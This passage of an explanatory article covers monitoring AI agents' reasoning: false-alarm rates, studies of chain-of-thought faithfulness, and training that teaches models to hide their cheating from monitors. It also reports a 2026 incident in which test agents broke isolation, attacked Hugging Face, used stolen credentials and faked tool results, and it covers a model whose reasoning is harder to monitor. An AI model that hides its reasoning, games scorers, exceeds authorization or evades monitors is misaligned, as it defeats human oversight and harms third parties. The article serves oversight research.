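| Medium | 80% | 0.1% | 44 |
| High | 60% | 0.01% | 86 |

A low threshold makes sense if an alarm only pauses the agent for a minute while another model does a second review, but less sense if an engineer has to spend an hour on every alarm.

The monitor in METR's maths experiment, described earlier, performed well, but if only one solution in 1,000 had used a clue, about 97 of every 100 alarms would have been false.

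The rates also depend on whether they are measured per action or per run. A monitor with a 1% false alarm rate per action would raise at least one false alarm in 63% of good runs that are 100 actions long, if its mistakes were independent.

A second reader can remove many false alarms. If it confirms 90% of the 95 real cases and 5% of the 999 false alarms, about 63% of the alarms it confirms will be real. But two language models that read the same misleading sentence may well make the same mistake, so it is better if the second reader sees different evidence, such as the files the agent changed.

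### With and without the reasoning

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) studied models that cheat at coding tasks. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that monitors reading the reasoning caught this cheating with high reliability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2025 study as evidence that access to the reasoning often improves monitoring substantially. Results for other kinds of misconduct are less clear. Bürger and colleagues call the evidence mixed for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

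*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) tested open-weight models on questions with misleading hints. When a model acknowledged in its reasoning that the hint had influenced it, its answer left this out 55.4% of the time, and more than 90% of the time for two of the models. Only 0.5% of cases had an acknowledgement in the answer but none in the reasoning. In 11.8% of the cases where a hint had an influence, neither text acknowledged it, so no monitor could have found it there.

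*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) also found that action-only monitors did much worse than monitors with access to the reasoning. Looped models run the same layers several times before writing each token. In some examples from one small model, extra loops shortened the final answer, which no longer explained how a cue in the prompt had affected the choice, although the reasoning still did. The researchers picked these examples to illustrate the problem, and the pattern wasn't consistent.

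Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure systematically how much a monitor can learn from an agent's deliberation in *Monitoring Monitorability*. The paper distinguishes three things a monitor may have to predict: what the output is like (is this program a cheat?), what steps the model took (did it think about the tests?), and what influenced the model (did it answer badly on purpose?).

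Questions about influence are the hardest to score, because nobody can see whether a hint changed one particular answer. Researchers can only run the model many times with and without the hint and compare. If p₁ is the share of runs that give the hinted answer when the hint is present, and p₀ is the share when it is absent, then

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

is the smallest share of hinted answers that must owe something to the hint. The score divides the share of those answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint by R, up to a maximum of 1.

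Suppose a model gives the hinted answer 60% of the time with the hint and 15% without it, so R is 0.75. If the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 30% of the hinted answers, the score is 0.30 / 0.75, or 0.4. A model that always said the hint influenced it, whether or not that was true, would score 1, so Guan and colleagues also check how often the monitor correctly finds that the hint had no influence.

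### Checking the argument or checking the answer

A monitor can score well even if it is bad at reading reasoning. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) showed this in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, using 237 step-by-step solutions that three leading models wrote to 79 hard physics questions. Physicists looked for the first false step in 174 of the solutions, and two language models did so in all 237. One of those two models had also written a third of the solutions. The lead author settled disagreements. In the final labels, 130 solutions were sound and 83 had errors and wrong answers. The remaining 24 reached the right answer through a false step, so they are a useful stand-in for misconduct that leaves an acceptable result.

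Eight language models then monitored the solutions. They achieved a balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of sound solutions they correctly passed, of 0.637, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Also giving the monitors the correct answer raised their balanced accuracy to 0.796.

Most of this gain came from comparing answers. The monitors' catch rate rose by 30 percentage points on solutions with wrong answers. It fell by about 8 points on solutions with right answers but false steps, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

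The researchers then gave seven of the monitors wrong answers labeled as correct. When the supplied answer matched that of a flawed solution, flagging fell by 39 percentage points compared with giving the monitors no answer. When it contradicted a sound solution, flagging rose by 58 points. In 83% of these new alarms, the monitor wrongly identified an error in the middle of the argument.

Only 24 solutions contain a hidden error, and the lead author had to decide the label for 16 of them. Experts also find such errors hard to identify. The physicists and the language models that prepared the labels agreed on whether a solution had an error 79% of the time, and on the exact step only about half the time. But the effect of the false answers doesn't depend on those 24 cases, and it was in the same direction for all seven monitors. A developer who tests a monitor with an answer key should therefore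 expect it to do worse on an agent's real work, which has no key.

The jury that Li and colleagues tested on security analyses did badly even when it had the correct answer. Of 34 incorrect analyses from three models, it marked only 4 as incorrect. All three jurors accepted a claim that certain characters in a string would make a program write past the end of its memory, although the functions involved all stop at the same character, so the overflow couldn't happen. Under a stricter marking scheme that required them to quote the code, the jurors rejected almost everything.

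Li and colleagues' other monitor checked for the influence of hints from a supposed authority. A simpler rule that used only the final answer did just as well, so the monitor's success doesn't show that reading the reasoning helped.

Li and colleagues want anyone who claims a system is under effective oversight to state what the monitor could read, what it was meant to detect, and which parts of the claim were tested rather than assumed. This would at least make it harder to present a test of faithfulness as evidence that a monitor works, or the reverse.

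### Do hard tasks force informative reasoning?

Optimists about monitoring can fairly reply that most of the known failures come from tasks the model could have done without writing anything. On such a task, the model may settle on an answer internally and then write a justification that leaves out the real influence. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) argued that reasoning becomes monitorable when the model can't reach the answer without it. This extends Korbak and colleagues' point that long chains of dependent steps have to pass through the text. According to Bürger and colleagues, the earlier experiments that clearly met this condition found perfect or nearly perfect monitorability.

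Bürger and colleagues have since found that reasoning can be necessary for an answer and still leave out something that systematically influenced it.

A narrower version of the argument can still hold despite this result. An agent may have to write pages of reasoning to repair a database, but it may need hardly any to decide not to make a backup first, so that decision could be missing from the text. A monitor should have a better chance of catching misconduct that itself takes long planning, such as breaking into a company's network through several machines. Bürger and colleagues expect reasoning to become monitorable when the misconduct itself requires enough consecutive steps, but they haven't tested this. They don't extend this prediction to models that developers have trained against a monitor, or to models that can control their reasoning well or write illegibly.

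For now, a developer can't assume that a monitor will catch misconduct just because the agent's task is hard. Small decisions can do the most damage, as when an agent had to choose between deleting old downloads and deleting the company's only backups.

### Rewarding reasoning that looks clean

A developer whose monitor catches an agent cheating may want to lower the agent's reward during training whenever the monitor objects to its reasoning. The agent can avoid this penalty by no longer cheating or by no longer writing about it, and the second option earns more reward if cheating is still rewarded. Anwar and colleagues cite Baker and colleagues' finding that training against a monitor can leave the bad behaviour in place while the text shows less of it.

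Anwar and colleagues deliberately produced an extreme case by training a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to pass the tests it could see while avoiding alarms from a monitor that read its reasoning. The model then cheated in 86.3% of its programs, and the monitor caught 1.4% of those. Including false alarms, the monitor flagged fewer than 2% of all programs. A developer who saw only that last figure would think the model almost never cheated.

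Hiding the reasoning from graders during training removes the direct pressure on it, because the graders reward only the answer or the actions. OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). A developer that does this gives up a way of punishing bad intentions, but can still use the monitor to find out whether training has gone wrong.

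This precaution helps, but it doesn't guarantee readable reasoning. Anwar and colleagues cite work by Hadida and colleagues (2026) in which models learned to obscure their reasoning even though graders judged only outputs. Rewards for correct answers may also make the written reasoning a less accurate record of the calculation, as happened with the cave-maze model. Developers often reward short reasoning because long reasoning costs money. When Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, to write less, a language-model judge found its reasoning less complete and less readable. On one set of science questions, the judge's score fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4.

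### Training for monitorability

If training can damage monitorability, it might also repair it. The obvious method is to reward the model whenever a monitor judges it correctly. Anwar and colleagues note that earlier attempts at this brought limited and inconsistent gains, and that the method requires labelled examples of whatever the monitor is meant to catch. Their own method uses neither labels nor a monitor.

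The idea is to reward reasoning that makes the model's output easier to predict. The model answers the same prompt several times, and for each answer, the software calculates how likely the model was to give it after its own reasoning and after the reasoning from each of the other attempts. Leaving out an adjustment for length, the reward for an attempt is

log(probability after its own reasoning) − log(average probability after all the attempts' reasoning)

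Suppose a model makes four attempts at a coding task, and in the first it edits the tests. The probability of that output is 0.8 given the first attempt's reasoning, and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 given the reasoning from the other three. The average is 0.3, so the reward is log(0.8 / 0.3), or about 0.98. If all four attempts had begun with the same empty phrases, the probability might have been 0.3 every time, and the reward would have been zero. Averaged over many attempts, the reward estimates the mutual information between reasoning and output, which is how much the reasoning helps predict the output beyond what the prompt already does.

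Anwar and colleagues added a ceiling to the reward, so that training concentrates on the least informative reasoning instead of text that is already clear. They also added a penalty that applies if the same reasoning starts to lead to different outputs than before. Without this penalty, the model could raise its reward by giving ordinary phrases private meanings that no monitor would understand.

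They tried the method on the cheating Qwen model. The figures for the two retrained versions are averages over several training runs.

| Version | Programs that cheat | Programs that really work | Cheats caught | Other programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Retrained without the penalty | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Retrained with the penalty | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

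In 1,000 programs, the monitor would have missed about 850 cheats before the full method and about 170 after it. Most of that improvement comes from the model cheating less, since the monitor would have missed only about 260 even if its detection rate had stayed at 1.4%. When Anwar and colleagues swapped reasoning between the two versions of the model, they found that it had mainly learned to produce reasoning that led to correct code. That is welcome, but it is different from teaching a model to be open about its cheating.

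The method also worked on a customer-support model that other researchers had taught to hide product defects. When a product had defects, the model denied them 55.6% of the time, and the monitor caught 39.5% of the denials. After retraining, the model denied defects 24.5% of the time, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the denials. For the model trained to write less, retraining recovered 56% of the lost monitorability on science questions and 24% on competition mathematics.

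On an undamaged model, the gains were smaller but still useful. Two monitors predicted more accurately whether the model would give unsafe answers on three sets of harmful requests. In the best case, one monitor's balanced accuracy rose from 0.64 to 0.75.

Researchers deliberately created most of the failures in these experiments, using fairly small or specially trained models. Anwar and colleagues leave open whether the method works on failures that arise naturally in stronger agents, and whether its benefits survive further training or pressure on the model to evade a monitor. Readable reasoning may also have to be longer, as in one ethics test where it roughly doubled in length.

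Another limitation is that the method rewards reasoning for helping to predict what the model will do, whereas an overseer might also want to know why the model does it. For example, an agent that writes "I'll delete folder 12 to free up space" makes its action predictable even if something else led it to choose that folder.

### What the Hugging Face transcripts revealed

Investigators had to look for such reasons after July 2026, when OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a hacking test that required each agent to break into a target program using a particular weakness. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI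 and analysed about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' full reasoning.

METR concluded from the agents' reasoning that they mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, although their actions alone would suggest that they wanted to steal the answers. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they hoped to make the scorer pass them anyway. In the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts, and 21 in helping other agents or the group. The main motive seemed to be learning about the scorer for about 60 agents and finding solutions or transcripts for about 30, although METR thinks the two were often hard to tell apart.

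The reasoning also showed that agents often knew they had no permission. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Some questioned whether the attack was ethical, and one decided not to take part, but such doubts rarely changed what agents did. A monitor that read this reasoning in time would have had good reason to raise an alarm. METR didn't study how well the monitoring worked, because the agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of safeguards.

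The count of motives is somewhat uncertain because GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, assigned the labels, and the investigators had no time to check them in detail. Sol was also one of the two models that carried out the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change with a harmless description, and Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators didn't catch Sol lying, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed.

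Most of the transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and about 7% contained some tool results that the agents had faked. All the fakes METR found were small, obvious tests, but better fakes would have been harder to find. The agents showed much less interest in disguising their reasoning. METR suggests that they may have learned in training not to worry about graders reading it, since OpenAI tries not to grade it.

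It is also uncertain whether the motives in the text caused the agents to attack. The restart test suggested earlier could check this, but METR had no access to the research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

### Less to read in GPT-6 Astra

Seven weeks after the attack, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the model, published on 3 September, states that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol and that its reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information. The model's system card, a longer safety report, calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. The card also reports lower monitorability at most output lengths, so the decline can't be due only to Astra writing less.

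The overview gives no percentage for the decline. Forkast, a trade publication, reports percentages for a related property, controllability, which is how well a model can control what appears in its reasoning. Controllability rose from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% for Astra. Forkast counts the rise as an improvement, but overseers have reason to worry about it, because a model that can shape its reasoning on request may also be able to leave things out.

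OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when testers pushed it to. The company stresses that its concerns rest largely on such tests, and that it has seen no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text. But the system card, as quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, reports decreases in monitorability on OpenAI's standard tests, which include conditions where nobody encourages the model to evade monitoring.

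OpenAI still monitors its models' reasoning, and it announced in August that it was expanding this monitoring during development. It now also applies misalignment monitoring whenever outside customers use Astra with tools. But it regards training the model to behave well as the main protection. It also isolates its internal systems more strictly and requires Astra-class models to pass an alignment evaluation before employees can use them. It wants methods of auditing models that don't depend on the chain of thought, which could include reading activations.

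Astra seems to behave better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the argument for relying on its training. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misconduct as Sol. If those flags depended on the models' reasoning, some of the drop could be because Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor. A monitor that caught 80% of Sol's misconduct and 40% of Astra's would raise half as many flags for Astra even if both models misbehaved equally often. Separate counts from monitors that see only actions would help show whether Astra misbehaves less, since detecting misconduct that is plain from the actions doesn't depend on the reasoning.

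Other developers may go further. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes Astra as a looped model. Several safety experts feared that this design would set a precedent and eventually lead to models whose reasoning nobody can read. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. Without such a standard, a company that keeps its models' reasoning readable may have higher costs than its rivals. In Anwar and colleagues' experiment with shortened reasoning, the model had to give up about a fifth of the reduction in length to recover just over half of the monitorability it had lost.
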